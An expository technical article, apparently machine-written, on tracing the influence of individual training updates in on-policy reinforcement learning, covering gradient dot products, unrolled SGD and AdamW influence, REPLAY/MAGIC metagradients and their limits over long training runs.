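# Tracing a training update through later policy updates and the rollouts they produce

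## What is being traced, and why is on-policy training hard to trace?

Data attribution methods link a trained model's behaviour to the training examples behind it. Most assume supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed before training and an investigator can search it afterwards for the examples that mattered. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, often leaves no such dataset. In its on-policy form, the model, or policy, generates its own training data, learns from them briefly, discards them and generates more. Researchers train simulated robots and fine-tune language models this way.

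Suppose such a policy has acquired some tendency, and someone wants to know which earlier updates produced it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this kind, in which a simulated car on a highway came to choose "slower" more and more often when tailing another vehicle. The car learned to do this from records of its own driving, and the policy that produced the records of round forty had been trained on rounds one to thirty-nine. Saving every record would not remove the difficulty, because a change to round one would have changed the records the car produced from round two onward.

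### One round of training

At the start of a round, the current policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameter vector $\theta$, acts in its environment and fills a buffer with rollouts. A rollout is one episode, or for a language model one response, together with its rewards. The learner splits the rollouts into records, each of which holds a state, the action the policy took there and some numbers computed from the rewards. (For language models, Hu and colleagues treat a prompt and its whole response as a single record.) Each gradient step then computes the gradient of a loss on a minibatch of records and moves $\theta$ a small distance against that gradient. In Hu and colleagues' usual settings, a round collects 2,048 records and passes over them ten times in minibatches of 64, which makes 320 gradient steps, with each record used in ten of them. The learner then empties the buffer, and the updated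 policy refills it with new rollouts.

The loss has to turn rewards into a direction for $\theta$, although the rewards themselves usually have no derivative: a game score or a classifier's verdict is just a number. The score-function identity gets around this. For a distribution $p_\theta$ and any function $g$ that does not itself depend on $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[g(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

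The proof takes one line, since $\nabla\log p = \nabla p/p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_x g(x)\,p_\theta(x)=\sum_x g(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,g(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x).$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$ is the score function. Suppose a policy picks action A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action B otherwise, with reward 1 for A and 0 for B. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative is $p(1-p)$. The score of A is $1-p$, so the right-hand side of the identity also gives $p\cdot 1\cdot(1-p)$, and one can estimate it by sampling actions, without differentiating the reward. For a whole rollout, the log-probability is a sum of terms for the environment's transitions, which do not contain $\theta$, and terms $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the policy's actions, so the learner does not need to know how the environment works. Setting $g$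 to a constant shows that the score averages to zero, so the learner can subtract any baseline that does not depend on the action from the reward to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient.

Advantages put this to use. An advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better action $a_t$ worked out than the policy's average behaviour from state $s_t$. The standard estimator, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it, is

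$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where the hat on the expectation means an average over the collected records. To get $\hat A_t$ the learner usually trains a value function $V$, which predicts future reward from each state, and adds up the surprises $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ from step $t$ onward, with weights that shrink at each later step ($\gamma$ discounts future reward). If $V$ predicts 5 here and, after a reward of 1, predicts 6 in the next state, then with $\gamma=1$ the surprise is 2.

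### Why the loss contains a ratio

The identity holds at the parameters that generated the samples. After the first gradient step the policy has moved and the buffer has not. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain loss often led to destructively large updates, and their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a repair. It weights each advantage by a ratio $r_t$: the probability that the policy now gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the same action had under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the parameters that collected the buffer. PPO also limits how far this ratio can profitably go:

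$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

The learner maximises this quantity. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a record whose advantage is positive and whose ratio has reached 1.25 is on the flat part of the function, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative at the same ratio, the gradient remains and pushes the ratio back down, because the policy has made a bad action more likely. A second version of PPO replaces the clipping with a penalty, subtracting $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where the KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, the objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82,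 and the best version of the penalty averaged 0.74.

Clipping performs better there, but it puts a corner in the loss, where methods that trace changes by differentiating through training work badly. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which traces influence across rounds, uses the KL version for that reason.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training a language model on mathematics. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and a KL penalty but needs no value function. The learner samples a group of answers to one question and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In each round of the *DeepSeekMath* run, the learner sampled 64 answers per question and then took a single gradient step.

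### Occurrences, targets and derivatives

A record used in ten gradient steps can matter in one and not in another, as the clipping example shows. Liu and colleagues therefore trace the *occurrence*, which is one use of one record in one gradient step. Deleting an occurrence means removing its term from that step's minibatch gradient and leaving the other terms unchanged. When this definition is applied to GRPO, the deleted answer's reward still counts toward the mean and standard deviation used to compute the other answers' advantages. The deletion therefore removes the answer's own gradient term but not its effect on the other answers' terms.

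The *target function* $f(\theta)$ is the quantity, measured on the final model, whose change we want to explain. For the car it might be $\log\pi_\theta(\text{slower}\mid s)$ in one tailing state $s$; for a chatbot, a toxicity score. Expected return, the average total reward, is the obvious choice, but it is noisy, and the episodes it averages over depend on $\theta$. Hu and colleagues replaced it with the average of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ over records from a fixed reference policy. Liu and colleagues adopt this target, with the final policy as the reference, and prove that its gradient at that policy equals the gradient of suitably normalised discounted return when the advantages are exact. In practice the advantages are estimates, so the target is a proxy for return. Liu and colleagues also flip its sign so that lower is better, as with a loss.

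The *leave-one-out effect* is the actual change in the target when one deletes the occurrence and trains again:

$$f(\tilde\theta_T)-f(\theta_T),$$

where $\theta_T$ are the final parameters of the real run and $\tilde\theta_T$ those of the run without the occurrence. With the flipped sign, a positive effect marks an occurrence that helped. Measuring it directly is close to hopeless at scale, since a single round in Hu and colleagues' settings contains 20,480 occurrences and each would need its own retraining.

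*Influence* replaces the deletion by a derivative. Multiply the occurrence's term by a weight $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=0$ is the training that happened and $\varepsilon=1$ is deletion, and write $\theta_T(\varepsilon)$ for the resulting final parameters. The influence is

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}f(\theta_T(\varepsilon))\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

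Using it to estimate the leave-one-out effect means extrapolating linearly from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=1$. One record out of 64 contributes a small part of one small step, so the extrapolation covers only a small change to that step, but later training can make the effect nonlinear in $\varepsilon$.

The second factor, $d\theta_T/d\varepsilon$, is difficult because every gradient step after the occurrence starts from slightly different parameters and so has a slightly different gradient. If the parameters shift by a small vector $v$, the gradient shifts by about $Hv$, where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $7\times10^{18}$ entries, too many to store. But the *Hessian-vector product* $Hv$ can be computed without storing $H$, because it is the gradient of the single number $\nabla\ell\cdot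 v$ with $v$ held fixed. This takes one extra pass of differentiation. For example, if $\ell=\theta_1^2\theta_2$, $\theta=(1,2)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $\nabla\ell\cdot v=2\theta_1\theta_2$, and its gradient is $(2\theta_2,2\theta_1)=(4,2)$, the first column of the Hessian.

Checking influence estimates against single deletions is also hard, because removing one record barely changes the final policy, while randomness in the environment changes it much more from run to run. Liu and colleagues mostly use the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) instead. They draw random subsets of records, add up the influence scores within each subset, retrain without the subset, and compute the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects. They used 100 subsets of 4,096 records, with 32 retraining runs for each. An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank the subsets correctly. Because LDS depends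 only on the ranking, it would not detect scores that were ten times too large. It also assumes that the influences of separate records roughly add.

### The gradient dot product

The simplest influence estimate drops the later steps altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed it for supervised learning under the name TracIn. Their starting point is a first-order expansion of one gradient step. With step size $\eta_t$ and minibatch size $b$, the part of the step that belongs to example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$, and so lowers the target by about

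$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z).$$

Two gradients that point the same way give a positive score, and TracIn adds these scores over all the steps that used $z$. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss for a minibatch step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. To avoid revisiting every step, the practical version evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. Garima and colleagues tested it by planting wrong labels in 10% of an image dataset and ranking each example by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two other methods.

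TracIn's dot product closely approximates the influence of an occurrence in the last gradient step, but for any earlier occurrence it leaves out everything that happens after the step it scores. Suppose the occurrence shifts a single parameter by 0.1 and the next step descends the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ with step size 0.5. That step halves the distance between any two starting points, so only 0.05 of the shift survives, but TracIn still counts 0.1. Where the loss curves downward, the shift grows instead. Liu and colleagues compared TracIn with real deletions, keeping the later rollouts fixed, and found that the two agreed well when they followed the effect for one round but diverged over longer spans of up to five rounds.

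Garima and colleagues do not think deletion is the right standard. If a dataset contains several copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the copies together taught the model something. Their score instead credits each copy for the steps it contributed. This is a fair point, and it has some relevance to on-policy training, where 64 answers to one question can include many near-duplicates. But someone who asks which updates produced a tendency usually wants to know what would have happened without them, and a sum of one-step gains also credits steps whose gains were wiped out by later training. The score's derivation also assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls unrealistic.

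Hu and colleagues applied the dot product to on-policy training by confining it to a single PPO round, during which the buffer is fixed. They score each record in the round against the target, using the policy at the start of the round as the reference. In a small grid-navigation game, the most harmful records tended to have advantages with the wrong sign or far from the true size. In the highway case, the most helpful records at first paired "slower" with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, whatever the state. Later they clustered in states that resembled tailing. Across their test environments, dropping harmful records before each update let the policy reach the peak performance of standard training, or match its performance at earlier points, in 20 to 67% fewer rounds. The scores therefore help in choosing what to train on next, but they cannot connect the car's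 habit in round forty to a record from round five, and Hu and colleagues say that the method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation.

### Two routes from one occurrence

Suppose the car trains for three rounds, and one occurrence in round one is a record in which the car, close behind another vehicle, chose "slower" and earned a positive advantage. If that occurrence gets slightly less weight, the gradient step ends at slightly different parameters, and the remaining steps of the round start from there. Those steps use records already in the buffer, so the data don't change during round one. The round ends with a policy that is slightly less likely to slow down.

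In round two, that policy drives. Even if it then trained on the same buffer as before, its gradient steps would start from different parameters and so end at different ones. This part of the influence, which passes through later parameter updates with the later data held fixed, is the *optimization effect*. But the buffer also changes, and on average it now holds somewhat more fast driving at close range and perhaps more collisions. Those collisions may teach the car to slow down after all, or the car may have fewer examples of slowing to learn from. The change in which rollouts the policy samples, and everything that follows from it, is the *sampling effect*. An occurrence in the final round has no sampling effect because there is no later training data.

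By round three, the policy's starting parameters reflect both effects. They differ partly because round two's steps started from different parameters and partly because those steps used different data. The combined difference affects both the policy's gradient steps and its next buffer. Anyone who retrains without the occurrence therefore has to decide whether to train the changed policy on the old rollouts or let it collect its own.

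The first route is ordinary differentiable arithmetic, which can be traced with Hessian-vector products. The second runs through random draws. A small change to the parameters either leaves the car's action the same or switches it to another, so an individual draw has no useful derivative, although its probability does. For this reason, Hu and colleagues stayed within one round, and warned that scores that ignore the sampling effect may have errors that compound exponentially from round to round.

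## How does one changed training step travel through the later steps when the data stay fixed?

If every later buffer stays the same, each later minibatch holds the same records, with the same stored advantages and action probabilities. Only the optimization effect remains, and we can trace it with calculus, one gradient step at a time.

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) derives how a change to one training step affects later steps in supervised learning with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and calls the result SGD-influence. The paper's goal was to find harmful images in ordinary datasets, but the derivation does not depend on where the minibatches come from.

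### The shift and its multipliers

Suppose record $z$ sits in the minibatch of step $s$, and give that occurrence the weight $1-\varepsilon$. Write $L_t$ for the average loss over the minibatch of step $t$; as before, $b$ is the minibatch size and $\eta_t$ the step size, or learning rate. Step $s$ then becomes

$$\theta_{s+1}(\varepsilon)=\theta_s-\eta_s\nabla L_s(\theta_s)+\varepsilon\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z),$$

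and every later step keeps its usual form, $\theta_{t+1}(\varepsilon)=\theta_t(\varepsilon)-\eta_t\nabla L_t(\theta_t(\varepsilon))$.

Let $\delta_t=d\theta_t/d\varepsilon$ be the shift. Since $\theta_s$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, the shift begins as $\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$: the learning rate times the record's share of the gradient. It points up the record's loss, because a record with less weight pushes the parameters less far down it. Differentiating a later step with the chain rule gives

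$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta_tH_t\delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product of these factors carries the shift to the end of training, and the influence of the occurrence is

$$\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\big]\,\frac{\eta_s}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z).$$

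Hara and colleagues delete a training example from every pass over the data, so they add up one such expression for each step that used it. Deleting a single occurrence of the example requires only one expression.

With a single parameter, the matrices become numbers. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss has curvature 1, each later step multiplies the shift by $1-0.1\times1=0.9$, so after ten steps the shift is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ times its original size. If the curvature is −0.5, so that the loss bends downward, the factor is 1.05 and the shift grows to 1.63 times its original size over the same ten steps. After a hundred steps, the first shift is 0.00003 times its original size and the second is 131 times. Very sharp upward curvature also makes a shift grow. At curvature 25 the factor is −1.5, so the shift changes sign at every step and reaches 58 times its original size after ten.

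### One backward pass for all occurrences

The formula seems to call for a separate calculation for each occurrence, because each has its own starting shift. But the target's gradient $\nabla f(\theta_T)$ stands at the left of every product, so one can multiply from that end. Each factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ is symmetric and can act on the vector to its left just as well as on the one to its right. The procedure starts with $u=\nabla f(\theta_T)$ and goes through the steps from last to first:

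1. Score every record in the minibatch of step $t$ as $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,u\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$.
2. Replace $u$ by $u-\eta_tH_tu$, which takes one Hessian-vector product, and go to step $t-1$.

At each point in training, $u$ measures how sensitive the final target is to a small change in the parameters. Suppose a one-parameter model takes three steps with one record each, a learning rate of 0.1 and curvature 1, and the records' gradients are 3, −1 and 2. If the target's final gradient is 2, the last record scores $0.1\times2\times2=0.4$. One step back, $u$ falls to 1.8 and the middle record scores −0.18. Another step back, $u$ falls to 1.62 and the earliest record scores 0.486. If a lower target is better, the records with positive scores helped.

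In a PPO round with the settings of Hu, Wu and colleagues, following each occurrence forward to the end of the round would take about 3.3 million Hessian-vector products. The backward pass takes 319 Hessian-vector products, plus one gradient and one dot product per occurrence. If $u$ is not updated, the procedure reduces to a gradient dot product.

### How well the estimate matched real deletions

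The influence is an exact derivative, so it only approximates the leave-one-out effect, which is a finite change. The true difference between the two runs follows the same recursion, with $H_t$ replaced by the average Hessian along the straight line between the two parameter vectors. The approximation is good if the curvature hardly varies along that line.

Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error of their estimate. For losses that always curve upward, with a small enough learning rate, the bound shrinks as training goes on. But it always exceeds their upper limit on the size of the true shift, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it too. For other losses, including those of neural networks, the bound contains an exponential in the square root of the number of steps, even with a learning rate that they lower for longer runs. That is a worst case, but it suggests the estimate may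 be unreliable over long runs.

Their experiments were small enough to check every deletion by retraining. They drew 200 training records from each of three datasets (census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits), deleted each record in turn, and compared the true effects with the estimates. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match. For logistic regression, whose loss curves upward everywhere, tau was 0.93 to 0.95. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on the census records and 0.45 on the other two datasets. An older method by Koh and Liang, which assumes that training has reached the minimum of an upward-curving loss, scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on the same networks. The network runs lasted only 100 steps, so the estimates lost a fair amount of accuracy even in a very short training run of a tiny model.

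Hara and colleagues then used the scores to clean data. They trained image classifiers for 20 passes over the data, removed the images that scored as most harmful, and retrained. Removing between 10 and 100 images lowered the error rate significantly on both datasets, and a version of the method that traced back through only the last pass did about as well as the full one. In the main experiment, however, they removed the images only from the last pass of retraining, so the result is good evidence that the scores work over several hundred steps at the end of a run, but little evidence about effects that start early.

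### Adaptive optimizers carry the change in their memory

The factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ belongs to plain SGD. Most large models learn with Adam or its variant AdamW, and PPO implementations usually do as well. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,$$

and moves the parameter by roughly $-\eta\,m/\sqrt v$. (AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at each step.) Deleting a record from one step changes $m$ and $v$ as well as the parameters, and the averages carry that change into later steps. The update is also no longer proportional to the gradient.

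The effect of deleting a record depends on the optimizer, even on the first step. If a minibatch has two records with gradients 3 and 1, its gradient is 2. Deleting the record with gradient 1 while still dividing by two lowers this to 1.5. Under SGD, the first step shrinks by a quarter. Under Adam, it stays the same because, after the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, $m/\sqrt v$ is $2/2$ before the deletion and $1.5/1.5$ after. If the next minibatch gradient is 2 in both runs, the deletion makes the second Adam step about 0.3% smaller at the standard settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. An estimate that assumes SGD would give a shift of a quarter of a step, when the actual shift under Adam is almost zero.

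The remedy is to follow the shifts in the parameters, $m$ and $v$ together. A parameter shift $\delta_\theta$ changes the gradient by $\delta_g=H\delta_\theta$. The shift in $m$ then becomes $\beta_1\delta_m+(1-\beta_1)\delta_g$, and the shift in $v$ becomes $\beta_2\delta_v+2(1-\beta_2)g\,\delta_g$. Both affect the next parameter shift through the derivative of $m/\sqrt v$. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a backward pass for this larger system and named it AdamW-influence. Their test measures exactly the leave-one-out effect of an occurrence. They removed one example from one step, continued training on the same minibatches, and computed the rank correlation between the estimated and true changes in loss. All the models in the table were trained with AdamW. The Llama model has one billion parameters, and the two MNIST models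 are small networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | Unrolling AdamW | Unrolling SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
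| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every row, and for the language models it raised the correlation by three quarters or more. The learning rate mattered at least as much. At the highest rates for the MNIST and Llama models, correlations stayed below 0.3 even with the matching optimizer. The implementation used for the SGD column replaces the Hessian with a sum of outer products of the examples' gradients. This sum never has negative curvature, so it cannot reproduce a shift that grows because the loss bends downward. Some of the gap may therefore come from this substitution rather than the optimizer.

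Deng and colleagues classify a mismatched optimizer as a configuration error, meaning that the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran. A wrong minibatch order or learning-rate schedule would also be a configuration error, but anyone with a training log can avoid those. Rounding and the slight randomness of graphics processors cause a separate kind of error, which Deng and colleagues found to be small. The rest of the error comes from the first-order approximation itself, which accounted for most of what remained in the fully connected network once they had matched the optimizer.

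### Going backward without storing everything

A backward pass needs the parameters of every step, in reverse order, and with Adam it also needs the running averages. Hara and colleagues saved all the parameters. Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, measured how much storage this takes for a network of 1.2 megabytes. Saving the parameters at each step took 1.9 gigabytes for the last pass over the data and 38.6 gigabytes for all twenty passes. They instead saved only the final parameters and used them in place of all the others. Cleaning data with the resulting scores worked about as well as with the original method. They argued that parameters change little during the last pass over the data, but this argument does not apply to the early rounds of on-policy training, when the policy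 is changing fastest.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found a way to keep the calculation exact. Their subject is the meta-gradient in general, a derivative taken through a whole learning process, which they write as one word. The thing one differentiates with respect to might be a learning-rate schedule, or a weight on each training example. They describe training as a chain of states $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t)$, where $s_t$ holds the parameters and whatever else the optimizer remembers. The backward recursion is then

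$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}.$$

The matrix $\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t$ is the *Jacobian* of one optimizer step. It gives the rate at which each number in the new state changes with each number in the old state. For plain SGD it is $I-\eta_tH_t$, and the recursion is the backward pass above. For Adam, the matrix also covers the running averages. Ordinary differentiation software computes each product without constructing the full matrix.

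The REPLAY algorithm saves a few training states and recomputes the others. For a run of 4,096 steps, it could save every 512th state. To go backward through the last 512 steps, it would rerun training from step 3,584 and save every 64th state, then rerun the last 64 steps and save every eighth, then rerun the last eight and save each one. After the backward recursion passes through those eight states, the program deletes them and recomputes the preceding eight. In general, for a run of $T$ steps, splitting each stretch into $k$ parts takes storage on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and the computation of $1+\log_kT$ training runs. With $k=8$, the 4,096-step example takes about 32 states and five runs. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained with Adam, one state in 32-bit numbers takes about 32 gigabytes, so saving every state would take about 130 terabytes, while saving 32 would take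 about one.

The scheme works only if rerunning a stretch of training reproduces the same states, so data order, augmentation and every other source of randomness must repeat. In on-policy training, a rerun that sampled new rollouts would reach different states, so going backward requires saving the rollout buffers.

REPLAY computes the derivative correctly, but Engstrom and colleagues found that for standard training procedures the correct derivative was often infinite or useless. They trace this to how jaggedly the final result responds to changes in the setup. Their test compares the results of three training runs, at the original setup $z$, at $z+hv$ and at $z+2hv$, where $v$ is a direction of change and $h$ is a small number. It measures how much the slope changes between the two intervals, divided by $h$. If $h$ is 0.1 and the results are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, the slope goes from 1 to −2,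 and dividing the size of that change by $h$ gives 30. Results of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 would give zero. They call a procedure with low values *metasmooth*, and they achieved low values by modifying the training procedure. For metasmooth procedures, the derivatives were informative enough to design corrupted training data that lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it to 91%.

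### Exact influence, one target at a time

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, applied REPLAY to data attribution. They give each training example a weight, compute the derivative of a target with respect to all the weights, and predict the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their derivatives. Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would turn out on average, but Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predict how one particular model would have turned out. Randomness then accounts for none of the difference between prediction and retraining. This also suits someone tracing a habit of one trained policy, who wants to know about that particular model.

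When random sets holding 1% of the training data were removed, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions were also right in absolute size. Prediction accuracy declined as the removed share rose toward 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

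These figures look far better than those of Deng and colleagues, partly because the tests differ. Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds of examples at a time from the whole run, while Deng and colleagues removed one example from one step. Summing many scores averages out errors in the individual ones. A high LDS is therefore stronger evidence for claims about groups of records than for a claim about one occurrence.

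MAGIC needs training to be smooth in the sense of Engstrom and colleagues. Without smoothness, Ilyas and Engstrom argue, no method that adds up separate contributions can predict the effect of removing training examples well. They often got smoothness by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. This matters little for a language model fine-tuned from a pretrained state, but for a robot policy trained from scratch, the scores would leave out the earliest rounds.

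The other limit is that each backward pass handles only one target function and in practice takes three to five times the computation of training. Explaining 500 separate chatbot responses therefore takes 500 passes. The target must also have a gradient with respect to the parameters. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC to decide which demonstrations people should record next for a robot. They cared about how often the robot succeeded, but measuring that would have required rollouts in the target environment, so they substituted the robot's error in predicting the actions of a small set of recorded demonstrations.

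### Many targets for fewer passes

Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from the sum of two targets' gradients returns the sum of their influence scores. An average over many states, such as the proxy for expected return that Hu, Wu and colleagues use, therefore takes one pass however many states it includes. Each target needs its own pass only when the separate scores matter.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, treat the separate scores as a table with one row per target and one column per training example. A backward pass can compute any weighted mix of the rows. They compute a limited number of mixes and approximate each row by the closest combination of them. Finding that combination requires the row's dot product with each mix, which they can get without knowing the row. They treat the mix as a set of changes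 to the example weights and carry it forward through training once, which gives a shift in the final parameters. The dot products of that shift with the targets' gradients give the needed numbers for all targets at once. Each mix thus takes one backward pass and one forward pass.

Which mixes to measure depends on the purpose. MAGE tries to reproduce the table as closely as possible, which favours the few targets with large scores. SPELL first scales the rows to a similar size, because LDS counts every target equally. With 100 backward passes for 500 test images, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.45 and MAGE reached 0.34 when 1% of the training data was removed. All 500 passes gave 0.91. For a language model of 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories, SPELL reached 0.55 with 100 passes, against 0.995 with all 500. A fifth of the backward passes therefore gives about half the LDS. That may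 be enough to see which groups of records matter for a large set of behaviours, and the few most important behaviours can still each have their own pass.

### How far back the derivative can go

MAGIC's best results come from fairly short training runs or from fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that learn a skill from scratch. They trained two GPT-2-style language models, with 86 million and 152 million parameters, on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic, and asked which 512-token blocks lowered the loss on a kind of problem missing from the training data. The smaller model's full run took 30,518 steps. During the backward pass, the vector that carries the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, and at the end 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite.

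This growth compounds, so a vector that starts with length 1 exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about $3\times10^{38}$, after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps. Blocks from before that point, the earliest in training, get no usable score.

The growth comes from multiplying Jacobians. A shift in the parameters has components in many directions, and each step multiplies each component by its own factor. Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and another −0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and a shift starts with size 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. After a hundred steps, the first component has shrunk to 0.00003 and the second has grown to 1.3. Almost nothing remains of the original shift except its component along the growing direction. In a real network the directions change from step to step, but the fastest-growing ones still dominate over thousands of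 steps. The loss can fall as usual while the distance between two nearly identical runs grows.

Lee and colleagues capped the vector during the backward pass, which did not change the trained model. All the scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two random seeds. Each value was computed from only twelve retrained subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero or from a moderately good LDS. A low LDS is not surprising, because a capped score is no longer the derivative, and even the exact derivative may predict the effect of a deletion poorly after so many steps.

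A derivative can greatly overestimate how far a small change to one training step moves the later parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter and the loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$, which has a local maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1. If training starts at 0, the gradient is zero and the parameter stays there. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small shift away from 0 grows at first by a factor of about 1.1 per step. Extrapolating from the derivative, a shift of 0.001 reaches 13.8 after a hundred steps, but the real parameter settles at 1. The derivative is correct for an infinitely small shift, but the range of shifts for which it is useful shrinks as fast as the derivative grows.

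Lee and colleagues' tests on shorter stretches of training fit this account. They restarted training from saved checkpoints, differentiated only the steps that followed, and checked the scores by removing 1% of the blocks and retraining. On the 152-million-parameter model, they placed four windows of 100 steps before, during and after the stage at which the skill appeared. With 48 retrained subsets per window, the median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one where the model had just begun to solve problems. They also tested a gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint on two windows of this model, and it scored only 0.21 and 0.13. Within a hundred steps, then, most of the accuracy comes from following the shift through the later updates.

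On the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, windows of 100 steps gave LDS values between 0.57 and 0.94, a window of 200 steps gave 0.28, and one of 400 gave −0.08. At the growth rate seen in the full run, 400 steps would lengthen the vector only five to seven times, which is far from overflow. The longer windows failed because the linear approximation no longer described the retrained models. Minibatch size also contributed, and in much of this comparison it changed along with the number of steps. Using 64 blocks per step gave an LDS of 0.08, while 512 per step over 25 steps gave 0.97 to 0.99. Larger minibatches presumably help because each deleted block is a smaller part of its step.

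Adam adds another source of instability. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which grows without limit as a parameter's recent gradients approach zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant under the root. With a constant of $10^{-6}$, the derivative cannot exceed 500. In Lee and colleagues' short windows, that value gave an LDS of 0.96, while the scores were not finite without a constant. Over the full run they needed a larger constant, but at $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic. Changing the optimizer to make attribution possible may therefore produce a different model from the one the trainer wanted to study, or one that lacks the skill in question.

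Deng and colleagues reach a similar view of the horizon from their one-example deletions. Their estimates were better when the learning rate was lower and when fewer steps remained after the deletion, because each step adds a small approximation error and these errors accumulate. They also give a formula that estimates the size of this error from the original run alone. Its ranking of examples correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the errors they measured by retraining, so an investigator can use it to discard scores carried through too many steps to be reliable. When they used the scores to choose training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked as well as looking to the end of training, or better.

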